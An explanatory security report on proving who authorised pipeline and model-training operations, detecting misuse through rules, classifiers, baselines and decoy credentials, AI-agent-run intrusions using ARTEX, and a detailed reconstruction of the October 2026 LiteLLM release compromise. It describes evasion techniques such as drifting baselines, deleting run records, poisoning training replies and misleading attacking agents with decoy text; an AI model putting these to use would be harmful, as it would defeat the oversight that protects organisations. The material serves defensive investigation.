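4. The storage log shows that this credential read 4,096 tickets and wrote the training file.
5. The registry shows that run 1842 produced version 48 of the model, together with a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents) that matches the stored file.

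If any ticket reads on Sunday morning carry a credential that doesn't lead back to an approved run, those are the ones to investigate.

GitHub supplies some of these values. A workflow can prove its identity to a cloud service with a signed token instead of a stored password, and the token contains the run number and attempt number. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) added an identifier for the individual job to the token. The receiving service must record these values in its own log, or they are lost when the token expires.

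According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, the audit log stores a hash of the token used for each action taken outside the website, rather than the token itself. A reviewer who finds a stolen token can calculate its hash and search the log for everything the thief did with it. This works for personal, OAuth and app tokens, but not when a thief signs in through a browser with a stolen password. Many entries also include a request number and the name of the program that sent the request, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*.

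In practice the chain tends to break in these places:

- **Shared credentials.** Quillmere's three Sunday jobs still share a token, so the chain stops at the storage log.
- **Different expiry dates.** After eight days, the reviewer may still have the workflow run but not the Git event that shows who copied the repository.
- **Changes made in the browser.** GitHub's exported Git events leave out merges that someone makes through the website or the API, according to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. A commit can therefore seem to arrive in the main code with no matching push.
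- **Files from an earlier run.** TanStack's release workflow used a file that the attackers had left in the cache. The release run's own number leads to the right repository and the right workflow, but not to the run that planted the file.
- **Duplicate entries.** GitHub may deliver the same event to the archive twice. A reviewer who counts lines could mistake one operation for two.

Software that converts logs to a common format saves a lot of work but can't fix these breaks. For example, Amazon's monitoring service can import GitHub's audit log and translate account changes, API activity and similar events into a shared set of fields, according to AWS's *Source configuration for GitHub Audit Log*. If GitHub never recorded the run number, the translated entry won't have it either.

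### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation records several of these links in one signed statement that accompanies the finished file. Under SLSA's build standard, someone starts a build, directly or through a trigger, and supplies parameters such as the commit to use. The build platform fetches the inputs, runs the steps and writes the statement. A customer then compares the statement with what they expect for that package.

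How far the customer can trust the statement depends on the platform. SLSA's *Build* standard has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | How hard the statement is to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | There is no statement |
| 1 | A statement exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform produces and signs the statement | Changes to the file after the build | It takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
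| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing keys away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build | It takes a flaw that most attackers couldn't exploit |

Attestations are most useful against an attacker who has stolen a publishing password. A customer who required a valid attestation from LiteLLM's normal pipeline would have rejected the malicious versions published in March 2026.

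They don't help in the same way against someone who can start the pipeline. SLSA says level 3 prevents tampering by people with compromised credentials, but this refers to interfering with a build while it runs. A thief who signs in as Visser and starts a release supplies the same kind of parameters Visser would. The platform then builds the file correctly and signs an accurate statement about it. No level could change this, because the statement describes a request the platform has already accepted and cannot establish whether Visser wanted the release. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 was also correctly signed.

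Version 1.2 of the standard adds a separate set of levels for source code, which describe how a change entered the repository. A customer could use them to reject code that skipped a required review. This is only a partial fix, because an attacker with a stolen account can also approve a review, and the repository's owner sets the review process.

SLSA's coverage of inputs is also limited. It rates each build on its own and sets no requirements for the libraries the build uses, and the list of those libraries may be incomplete. For a model, the most important inputs are the training data and the original model. A statement could give the hash of Quillmere's training file, which would prove that nobody swapped the file before training, but if an intruder had already rewritten a reply in the file, the hash would include the altered reply. OpenSSF still lists model provenance among the open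 challenges. If Quillmere's own training machine produced the statement, that machine would have to meet all of the SLSA level's requirements, but at present anyone who can submit a job can look for credentials there.

Quillmere can get closer to proof of authorisation by adding the authorisation record's number to the build's parameters. Before installing a model, the release step would look up the record and check that the commit and time match. A thief could copy a genuine number but would be limited to the approved code and hours. The record would still be the evidence that someone wanted the release, and the attestation would link the file to that record.

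### A full inventory or the most powerful identities first

A large company can start by describing the few identities that can release software or read everything. It may have thousands of jobs, and by the time it had described them all, the first entries would be out of date. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026) supports this order, reporting that attackers choose security scanners, common libraries and AI developer tools because of their elevated privileges in build pipelines. At Quillmere, an engineer could describe `data-prep`, `release-bot` and `file-connector` first, in a day or two.

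A full inventory is better than a short list drawn up from memory, or from what each job is for, because a short list would probably have missed what victims overlooked in three cases. Customers who no longer used Qubole wouldn't have put its role on a list of important identities. The possible route into Angular began in a less important repository. LiteLLM's security check sounds harmless, but that job could reach the publishing password.

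That is a reason to rank jobs by what they can reach, which requires at least a rough list of them all. The cloud provider and the code-hosting service can generate most of this list automatically, with each identity's name, permissions and date of last use. A company can sort the list in an afternoon, write full entries and authorisation records for the identities at the top, and ask about every role that nobody has used for months. Detailed descriptions of low-privilege jobs can wait, as long as someone regenerates the list each month to check whether any of those jobs has gained permissions.

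## Turning traces into alerts that people can act on

Once a company keeps good logs, somebody has to decide which entries deserve attention. Suppose a company much larger than Quillmere carries out 200,000 pipeline runs a month, of which 4 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

- Malicious runs flagged: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- Harmless runs flagged: 199,996 × 0.005 = about 1,000

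The detector raises about 1,004 alerts a month, and only about 4 of them are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one person has to work full time to find those 4.

In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained the problem with Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) ÷ P(alert)

The left-hand side is the probability that an alert comes from a real attack. P(alert) also counts alerts from harmless activity, and because almost all activity is harmless, those alerts make up most of it. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are.

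Axelsson imagined a small office in which 1 log entry in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion, the same proportion as 4 runs in 200,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alerts would be real. If it caught every intrusion but its false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Reducing false alarms therefore raises the share of real alerts much more than catching the last few attacks does.

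Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

A small company has fewer alerts to check but waits longer for a real one. With 2,000 runs a month and the same rates, Quillmere would get about 10 false alarms a month and about one attack every two years. An engineer who has closed 250 harmless alerts in a row will probably close the next one too, even if it is real.

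### Adding a second sign

Suppose the large company keeps an alert only if the run also shows a second, independent sign, which appears in 90% of malicious runs and 1% of harmless ones. About 3.4 of the 3.8 real alerts remain, along with about 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Staff now have about 13 alerts a month, of which 3 or 4 are real, and can check them all in a little over two hours. But the company now misses an attack every seven or eight weeks instead of every five months.

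This calculation works only if harmless runs that show the first sign are no more likely than other harmless runs to show the second, which is often untrue. For example, if the signs are an unusually large read and an unusual hour, an engineer who reprocesses a year of tickets overnight produces both. If 30% of the falsely flagged runs also show the second sign, 300 false alarms remain instead of 10.

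Companies also add signs to catch attacks the first would miss. This doesn't work if all the signs come from the same log, because an intruder who deletes the log removes them all.

A better second sign comes from a different system and has different innocent causes. For example, Quillmere could check whether a large read in the storage log has a matching authorisation record. Even a large read and a missing record aren't fully independent, since an engineer in a hurry may both reprocess a lot of data and forget to file the request.

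A second check can discard real findings along with false alarms. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested language models that look for weaknesses in workflow files, and using a model to filter the results removed some of both.

### Four methods compared

| Method | Main cost | Blind spots | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for acts that should never happen | Someone has to know the pipeline well and revise the rules when it changes | Attacks nobody foresaw; misuse that stays within the job's normal functions | Publishing outside the release job, new runners, changes to logging |
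| Sequences of individually normal acts | Logs that share identifiers, and time to write and test each pattern | Steps spread over weeks; steps that leave no entry | Exploration followed by bulk copying; a run that reads secrets and then disappears |
| Baselines for each job or identity | Several weeks of clean history, and regular review | Experiments; gradual changes; intrusions already under way | Builds and scheduled jobs that do the same thing each time |
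| Decoy credentials | Placement, upkeep and an alarm that someone always watches | Intruders who never touch a decoy | Secret stores, workflow settings and shared folders |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule works best when the act it flags has almost no innocent explanation, because then even a rare attack will stand out. Quillmere could raise an alert whenever `release-bot` changes any file other than the one with the version number, whenever a model enters the registry without a run number, or whenever someone pauses the copying of the audit log. Each rule would catch only a few kinds of attack, but there would be few enough alerts for an engineer to read them all.

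Broader rules are harder to maintain. Boros and Cotaie, in *Deep Dive into Hunting for LotLs Using Machine Learning and Feature*, describe rules that either flood staff with alerts about administrators' ordinary work or miss well-known attacks. How good the rules are depends on the writer's experience, and a set of rules can grow until it is easier to replace than to update.

*MalTool* (2026) shows the same trade-off in scanners that look for malicious code in the tools AI agents use. VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, raised no false alarms on harmless tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. Other scanners had mixed results. Two of the researchers examined 200 tools from the harmless set that one scanner had flagged, and found no explicitly malicious behaviour in any of them. The study tested the tools' code, not the logs of agents at work, so it doesn't show how well a company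 could detect an agent misusing an authorised tool.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A company can train a program on examples of attacks and ordinary work instead of writing every rule by hand. In an early example from Adobe, *Machine Learning and Feature Engineering for Detecting Living off the Land Attacks* (2022), Boros, Cotaie and colleagues collected 1,609 attack commands from public catalogues and compared them with 7.9 million commands from Adobe's own systems. Their program labelled features of each command, such as the programs, file locations and network addresses it mentioned, and a classifier used these labels to identify attacks.

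The best versions had an F1 score of about 0.95, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught). The study gives no separate false-alarm rate. If precision and recall were both 0.95, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 80 harmless commands, or 1 in 100,000, which is the rate Axelsson called for.

Attacks were about ten times as common in Adobe's test data as in the example of 200,000 runs. At the example's lower attack rate, about a third of the classifier's alerts would be false, compared with one in twenty in Adobe's data.

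The choice of test data is a bigger problem. Boros and colleagues removed by hand any command that could belong to either an attack or normal work, such as one that lists a firewall's rules. A careful living-off-the-land intruder uses exactly these commands. The data also contained very few attacks on pipelines. The label for Jenkins, a CI/CD server, appeared on about 220,000 harmless commands and one attack, and the label for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, appeared on 1.8 million harmless commands and no attacks. We can therefore learn very little from the score about detecting misuse of either system.

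In 2023, Boros and Cotaie reported an F1 score of up to 0.976 on a larger collection of 1,826 attack commands and 24 million harmless ones. One classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 when they removed the patterns that experts had written for known attacks, which shows that much of its success had depended on those experts' knowledge.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it describes detectors in use on tens of thousands of machines at Google. The detector for reverse shells starts with about 250 billion events a day. Simple rules reduce these to about 70,000, and a trained model reduces those to 5. Once duplicates are removed, Google's staff receive about one ticket every two days.

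The researchers also compared two models on a year of Google's command lines. One never changed after its initial training, while the other learned each day from the staff's verdicts on past alerts:

| Model | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 43 | 107 | 29% |
| Retrained daily | 53 | 30 | 64% |

Google can therefore keep false alarms low enough for people to read every alert, at least for some kinds of attack. But nobody knows how many attacks both models missed, or how many the simple rules had already discarded. Google's detector for living-off-the-land attacks produces only about one ticket a week, but it was too new to be included in the long-term accuracy measurements. All these detectors examine activity on computers, so they wouldn't detect an attacker using a stolen connector token to read files through a cloud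 service.

### Sequences of normal acts

In many pipeline attacks, no single action deserves an alert. MLOKit, the tool Hawkins and Thompson released for testing machine-learning platforms, has separate functions that check whether a stolen credential works, list the projects it can reach, list the datasets and models, and download them. An engineer may do any one of these with their own credential on an ordinary day. An engineer who already knows which model they need has less reason to do all of them, in that order, within a few minutes.

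Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, describes a similar problem in intrusions at South Korean financial institutions. The attackers used ARTEX, free software that sets AI agents to break into systems. No single request looked unusual. The attack became visible only when several weak signs appeared together:

- One session asked for an unusual number of different records.
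- The record numbers changed in a regular pattern.
- The replies contained large amounts of sensitive data.
- The same kind of query arrived from many network addresses at once.

Quillmere might benefit from an alert when a workflow run reads a publishing secret and then disappears from the list of runs within five minutes. The alert would have to use GitHub's audit log, because the run's record would be gone.

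The designers of a sequence detector have to choose how far back it looks. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested a model that examines each Windows command alongside others from the same hour. It caught 81.8% of attacks in its test data while wrongly flagging 1 harmless command in 1,000. BERT, an older language model, caught 69.7% at the same false-alarm rate. But the researchers hadn't tested the *SENTINEL* model on a large company's data, and it can't connect steps that are days or weeks apart.

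Google's living-off-the-land detector starts with about 6 billion events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 6 million false alarms. Google's simple rules reduce those events to 2,000, and the same rate would then produce about two false alarms a day. The real number might be higher, because those 2,000 are the harmless events that most resemble attacks.

### Baselines for a job or identity

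A baseline is most useful for a job that rarely changes. A build that downloads the same libraries each time, for example, has little reason to contact a new address. In March 2025, StepSecurity's monitoring product, Harden-Runner, detected a connection to a new address and so exposed the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a shared component that lists the files a change affects. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that more than 23,000 repositories used the component.

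The attacker obtained an access token for the maintainer's bot account and used it to redirect the component's version labels to a malicious commit. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counts 361 affected versions. The malicious code took secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the run log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. Sharma found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to an outside server.

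The malicious code raised the alarm when it downloaded a script from an address belonging to GitHub. A rule that trusted all of GitHub's addresses would have missed this. The baseline caught the download because it compared the exact address with the ones the workflow was expected to contact. If the attacker had put the whole script in the component, there might have been no unusual connection to notice.

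StepSecurity confirmed the attack the same afternoon it began, but it is unclear how quickly. Sharma dates the start of the incident to about 16:00 UTC on 14 March and StepSecurity's first confirmation to 17:00, while Esler dates the malicious commit to 16:57:45. GitHub didn't remove the component until 14:00 the next day, so workflows could keep running the malicious version for about 21 hours after the confirmation.

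Cloud accounts vary more than builds. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, tested a baseline on AWS logs from five organisations. Their model treats each log entry as a link between an account and a resource, such as a storage bucket, and learns which links to expect. It trained on about 57 days of logs and then examined the last three. The researchers compared it with simpler rules that flagged acts unusual for an account, errors and sudden bursts of activity. A cloud-security expert reviewed every alert from both:

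| Result across the five organisations | Learned baseline | Simpler rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,066 | 3,358 |
| Alerts the expert considered possibly malicious | 124 (12%) | 76 (2%) |
| Alerts of medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |

The learned baseline was clearly better, but the expert still judged 88% of its alerts harmless. All four alerts of high or critical risk came from one organisation. The expert reviewed only what at least one method had flagged, so the study can't show how many attacks both missed. The result also depends on one person's judgement.

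Pipelines cause many false alarms. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) found that CI/CD activity accounted for about 31% of its system's false alarms, because automated releases send requests much faster than people do. Employees' foreign travel caused 38%, and administrators working at night caused 21%. The researchers reduced the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 4.1% by judging pipeline identities separately and letting staff declare travel and maintenance in advance. At 4.1%, the company with 200,000 runs would still get about 8,200 false alarms a month. An intruder who acts during a declared maintenance period also benefits from the extra trust.

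### How a baseline goes wrong

Quillmere's preparation job reads about 4,100 tickets each Sunday. Suppose the company calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of how much the counts vary) for the past eight weeks, and raises an alert when a new count is more than three standard deviations above the average. With a typical standard deviation of 200, the limit is 4,700 tickets.

If an intruder copied an extra 4,000 tickets in each of the last four of those weeks, the average would be 6,100 and the standard deviation about 2,000. The limit would rise to about 12,100, and the intruder could double the theft without triggering an alert. If the theft had continued for all eight weeks, the limit would be 8,700. A system that also flagged unusually low counts would raise its first alert on the Sunday the intruder stopped, because the count would fall back to its usual level.

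Authorised work can distort the baseline even more. After an engineer reprocesses a full year's tickets (212,000), the limit rises to about 236,000 and stays there for the next eight weeks. An intruder could copy the same tickets during that time without triggering an alert. A patient intruder could instead read 5% more tickets each week. The count would double in about 14 weeks, but the limit would rise with it.

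Quillmere can avoid the second problem by leaving approved exceptions out of the calculation. The authorisation record helps with all three problems, because it allows 3,500 to 5,000 tickets whatever happened in previous weeks. If Quillmere wins enough new hotels to push the count past 5,000, someone has to spend a few minutes approving a new range, so the software can't accept the change by itself.

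Nandan and colleagues had the same problem with their cloud logs. If the training data had included a burst of refused requests, the model would have learned to treat such bursts as routine, so they trained it to treat known warning signs as suspicious however often they appeared. This doesn't help against an intruder whose requests all succeed. The model also didn't flag it when someone deleted a storage bucket by hand, because the same account had recently done other things with that bucket.

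Google's daily retraining is safer in this respect than a baseline that updates itself on all observed activity without review, because staff investigate each alert and the model learns from their findings.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential avoids most of the base-rate problem because legitimate work never needs it. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) reports that one of the company's thousands of decoys raised an alarm on 26 April 2025. An attacker had exploited a workflow that ran with privileges when outsiders proposed changes. By putting a command in a branch name, the attacker had taken credentials from the runner.

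One of the stolen credentials was a fake AWS key. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that the attacker tested it with TruffleHog, as the Qubole intruder did with stolen credentials. TruffleHog queried AWS for the identity the key belonged to, and that single request triggered an alert in the security team's Slack channel. The attacker later deleted the proposals and workflow runs, but staff already knew from the alert where the attack began.

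Grafana Labs says it contained the intrusion within minutes. In a later review, it reported that the attacker had exposed some credentials and a repository of internal tools but hadn't changed any code or reached production systems.

Both the placement and the type of decoy mattered. Grafana Labs had put one set of decoys among the secrets shared by all its repositories, to reveal any break-in, and others in individual repositories, to show which repository the attacker had entered. It had paid for a kind of decoy that TruffleHog couldn't recognise. TruffleHog can recognise some free decoys without contacting AWS, so those would have raised no alarm.

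Decoys still cause some false alarms. Several employees set them off while exploring, before the company had told staff about them. Telling staff reduces these alarms but also warns any dishonest employees. Decoys in public repositories are especially troublesome because automated scanners find and test them.

An early alert doesn't guarantee a good response. Grafana Labs detected the TanStack attack of May 2026 on the day it began but overlooked one stolen token. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that in most companies, an analyst who receives a decoy alert must still piece together what the intruder did from thousands of separate log entries.

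Decoys work well against intruders who collect every secret they can find. The Qubole intruder might well have set one off. But someone using Marsh's password to change a filter at Quillmere would have no reason to touch a decoy.

### Attacks run by AI agents

ARTEX, the software used against the South Korean institutions, appeared in July 2026 as a free penetration-testing tool. It contains no language model, so the user connects one and sets a goal, and a team of agents then looks for a way in. Vehent points out that the attackers in South Korea relied mainly on a model they could run themselves, so no AI company could stop them by closing an account.

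Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the software, of which 1,608 were running and open to the internet at the time. These figures don't show how many attackers there are, because one person can run several copies and some users may be legitimate testers. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names several established groups, including Salt Typhoon, that used the software to speed up work they already did, such as attacks on passwords.

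*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, November 2026) describes how Wiz has seen such attacks unfold. The agents often try many passwords, create test accounts and probe every service they can find. They also label their work in account names and requests, using words such as "pentest" and "recon" and rising task numbers. But they often send each request from a different home internet address, so blocking addresses achieves very little.

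One campaign, which Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester, targeted more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November, using more than 220 addresses against one of them. In the only successful attack described, the attacker used stolen credentials to enter private repositories and create branches with workflows that collected secrets and used the pipeline's own identity to access the cloud. At the same time, the attacker used a token stolen from a running application to start a container with unusual privileges, and eventually gained control of the whole cluster. Wiz's existing rules, which did not depend on identifying ARTEX, detected the activity, including the creation of the privileged container.

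Living-off-the-land attacks are better detected with fixed rules about the action itself, decoys, and sequences of events linked by an identity or the data it reads instead of by a network address. A rule that looks for "pentest" takes little effort and is worth having, but anyone can change the labels in free software. The company's own testers may also use the word, so staff would need to check whether someone had ordered a test.

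The best measurements for decoys come from Tracebit, a company that sells them. Its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of a modified ARTEX in a replica of an AWS environment with nine decoys. The agents touched a decoy in every run. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models and about twelve and a half minutes for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. Some decoys also contained text meant to mislead the agents, such as a false report describing vulnerable systems as decoys. The agents reached their goal in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without decoys.

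Tracebit chose the environment and where to place the decoys, so a large company with a few scattered decoys should expect slower and less certain results. Tracebit also points out that a noisy attack can still go unnoticed. In one intrusion that Google investigated, an agent produced 240 log events while trying to run commands on a server, but someone still had to find them among everything else the company had logged.

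The speed of attacks makes this harder. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes "machine-speed intrusions", and Tracebit cites a case from Google's investigators in which an attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. An alert that someone reads the next morning would only help with the cleanup. Quillmere could safely disable a credential automatically when its holder touches a decoy, because decoys rarely cause false alarms. If it did the same for every unusual count, it would keep interrupting its own training.

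Wiz's cases may make agent-run attacks look noisier than they are, because quiet ones are harder to find. An attacker could also tell the agents to work slowly and leave out the labels. The thieves who tested a stolen model key with a few requests and then waited several days were already more careful than the ARTEX-Harvester attacker.

Suppose an intruder controls the machine that runs Quillmere's preparation job and uses the job's own token to copy 300 extra tickets each Sunday between 1 and 3 a.m. This brings the total to 4,400, which is below the baseline's limit and within the approved range. The intruder breaks no rule about hours or identities and never touches a decoy, yet after a year they have 15,600 tickets. They still have to send the tickets out, so Quillmere's best chance of catching them is to watch where the machine sends data. An intruder who instead altered a few replies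 each week to change what the assistant learns wouldn't need to send anything out.

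## Investigating a suspicious operation: the LiteLLM release of October 2026

Whoever receives an alert about a pipeline has to find out whether somebody entitled to order the operation did so. The following procedure begins with the evidence most likely to disappear:

1. Save any logs that someone could delete or that will soon expire. Copy them to an account that the suspected identity can't write to.
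2. Find the request and the approval. Start with the authorisation records, then look for anything else that someone wrote beforehand, such as a customer's complaint.
3. Ask the people named in those records, through a channel that the suspected account doesn't control.
4. Compare the code version and the destination with what they approved.
5. Trace the token backwards to where it came from and forwards to everything it touched.
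6. Classify the operation as authorised, mistaken, malicious or undecided.

If data is leaving the company or customers are installing a suspicious package, staff should stop that first and investigate afterwards.

The reviewer should phone Marsh on a number that Quillmere had on file before the alert, because an intruder with Marsh's password may also be able to answer Marsh's email and chat messages. "What did you run on Sunday?" is a better question than "Was that you?", because a busy engineer may say yes to the second without checking. The answer also has to match the logs. If Marsh remembers reprocessing one month of tickets and the log shows a year, the reviewer still has to explain the difference.

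The table applies the four verdicts to the night when Quillmere's preparation identity read 212,000 tickets:

| Verdict | What supports it | Example at Quillmere | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Someone entitled to decide confirms the request, and the operation stayed within it | Marsh and Visser had agreed to reprocess the whole year | Close the alert and file the missing record, marked as late |
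| Mistaken | A person or program with legitimate access went beyond the request without meaning harm | Marsh meant to reprocess one week but left the start date empty | Undo the effects and correct the job |
| Malicious | Someone used an identity without its owner's knowledge, or knowingly exceeded their own authority | Marsh ran nothing, and the requests came from an unfamiliar address | Cut off access and replace credentials |
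| Undecided | Records are missing, or nobody can reach the people involved | Marsh is on a flight, and the log doesn't show where the requests came from | Replace the credential anyway and set a date to look again |

Replacing one credential usually causes much less trouble than wrongly closing an undecided case as harmless, which a tired reviewer may be tempted to do. A note of which record was missing helps the company start keeping it.

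### How an intruder took over LiteLLM's release pipeline

In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, the company behind LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository and began signing its container images, among other measures. Those defences were in place on 21 October, when the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

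Two days later, LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published the fullest account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). It traces the attack to 27 May, when a settings file in a public repository exposed a master key. The key gave access to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

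On 10 October, an intruder entered the platform with the key and took the GitHub token that the agents used to file their proposals. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation rather than to a limited account for the platform, so the intruder could now change every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but changes made with this kind of token, which GitHub's command-line program uses, don't require that check.

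The intruder then created branches in internal repositories, with workflows that collected the secrets available to the CI/CD system. These included similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights, so the intruder could now act as three different people.

Next, the intruder set out to make the release repository fetch its source code from an account called Berri-AI instead of the company's real account, BerriAI. The intruder first tried to get the change approved like any other, but few people could approve changes there and the attempt failed. The intruder then used the owner's token to override branch protection, the rules that stop people from changing important code without review.

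Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account that works only on a physical device in the office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had also weakened this barrier by temporarily letting any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish corrections more often. The intruder started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

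In its first report, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later account casts doubt on whether the controls were independent, because Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the intruder relax or remove the approval rule too. They believe the intruder used separate tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit log. Keeping the office device might therefore have forced the intruder to make another visible change, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the release.

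Until the packages were published, this was a living-off-the-land attack, because the intruder used valid tokens, GitHub's own functions and LiteLLM's release pipeline. The malware ran afterwards, on customers' machines. Outside researchers could examine the published packages, but only LiteLLM has described what happened inside the company before 21 October.

### What each event looked like at the time

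Most of the times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), and the date of the web address is from Park. The last column lists checks that could have worked, but LiteLLM hasn't published enough of its logs to prove that they would have.

| Time (UTC) | Event | What looked normal | What didn't fit | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
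| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key and doesn't revoke it | Staff quickly overwrote the file | The key still worked | Trying the old key after the clean-up |
| 10 October, by 22:12 | The intruder enters the Agent Platform and takes the owner's token | The key was valid | LiteLLM had already listed it for revocation | An alert on any use of a key awaiting revocation |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | Workflows on throwaway branches send out secrets; the intruder deletes two runs minutes later | Owners may create branches and run workflows | The secrets went to an outside address, and the runs disappeared | An alert on runs that read secrets and then vanish; a call to the owner |
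| 13 October | Someone registers a web address resembling LiteLLM's | Companies often register similar names themselves | The address didn't belong to LiteLLM | A watch for new addresses resembling the company's own |
| By 21 October | The intruder fails to get the change of source approved | It went through the usual approval process | The new source had almost the same name as the real one | The approval rule worked; a call to the person named on the change could have exposed the theft |
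| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The intruder overrides branch protection and changes the source | An owner is allowed to do this | The owner skipped review on the repository that controls releases | An alert on every override, sent to someone other than the owner |
| 21 October, 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI | Two engineers had started and approved it, and the usual pipeline built it | Neither engineer had asked for it | A call to either engineer; a comparison of the source's name with the approved one |
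| 21 October, 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images | They carried the usual labels, including "latest" | They came from the same false source | The same comparison, before the labels move |
| 21 October, 11:53–11:54 | The intruder deletes the production and staging run records | Staff sometimes clear out old runs | These runs had published a release minutes earlier | An alert on the deletion of any release run; copies kept elsewhere |

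Trying the old key would have been the easiest of these checks, since it takes a minute and needs no monitoring software. How useful the alert on overrides would have been depends more on the company's habits. If LiteLLM's owner often bypassed review to release urgent fixes, staff might have ignored another alert.

### How long each stage took

The intervals below use 11:40 UTC on 21 October as the time of release.

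| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Exposure of the key to its use by the intruder | 136 days |
| First timed misuse of the owner's token to the release | 10 days, 13 hours and 29 minutes |
| Earliest time for the override to the release | 1 hour and 32 minutes |
| Release to the first outside report | 26 minutes |
| Release to the freeze of the package on PyPI | 1 hour and 43 minutes |
| Release to the removal of the last images | 2 hours and 40 minutes |

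The second interval starts at 22:11 on 10 October, when the intruder began creating branches. The owner's token was stolen earlier, so the real interval is slightly longer. The images appeared about seven minutes after the package, so they were available for about 2 hours and 33 minutes.

LiteLLM had more than ten days to discover the token theft before it could harm customers. The main clue was two short runs on a Saturday afternoon, Pacific time, which few companies would have noticed without an automatic alert.

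Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM did not become aware of the malicious release until shortly before 13:00. It was still before six in the morning on the Pacific coast, which probably explains much of the delay.

### Applying the six steps to the release

A LiteLLM employee who had begun checking the release at 11:45 would have had eight minutes to save the run records before the intruder started deleting them. Few people work that fast, so the records have to be copied automatically.

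Searching for the request and approval would have reassured the employee. One engineer's account had started the release and another's had approved it, as that week's rule allowed. LiteLLM had also published two trial versions of 1.107.0, so a final version was to be expected. The employee would have needed to look for evidence that someone had decided to publish it that morning.

A phone call to either engineer would probably have settled the question, because neither had started or approved anything. A message through GitHub would have been much less reliable, since the intruder held both engineers' tokens. In March, attackers had used the chief executive's GitHub account to close a public warning.

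People outside the company could also investigate the release by examining its code. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the published source files with LiteLLM's public repository. The release label for 1.107.0 pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose project file gave the version as 1.108.0. The published files matched a different commit, from 08:50 UTC, except for five edited files and the malicious additions.

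But a rule that rejected every difference would have been too strict, because four of the five edited files had gained a harmless line that also appeared in earlier legitimate releases. The fifth contained an instruction to include an extra folder, and Singh found neither the instruction nor the folder in any public commit. A reviewer who only counted the changed files could have mistaken the malicious edit for part of LiteLLM's usual packaging.

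The destinations were correct, because LiteLLM publishes on PyPI and in those container registries. For a release, the reviewer also has to check where the code came from. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) explains that the real pipeline had signed the packages, so the signature couldn't help with this check.

Tracing the tokens backwards leads from the two engineers to the workflows of 10 October, then to the owner's token, the Agent Platform and finally the key exposed in May. Tracing them forwards takes longer because the intruder had used the stolen access to enter several other internal systems, mainly to look for keys to AI models, and each of those systems had its own tokens.

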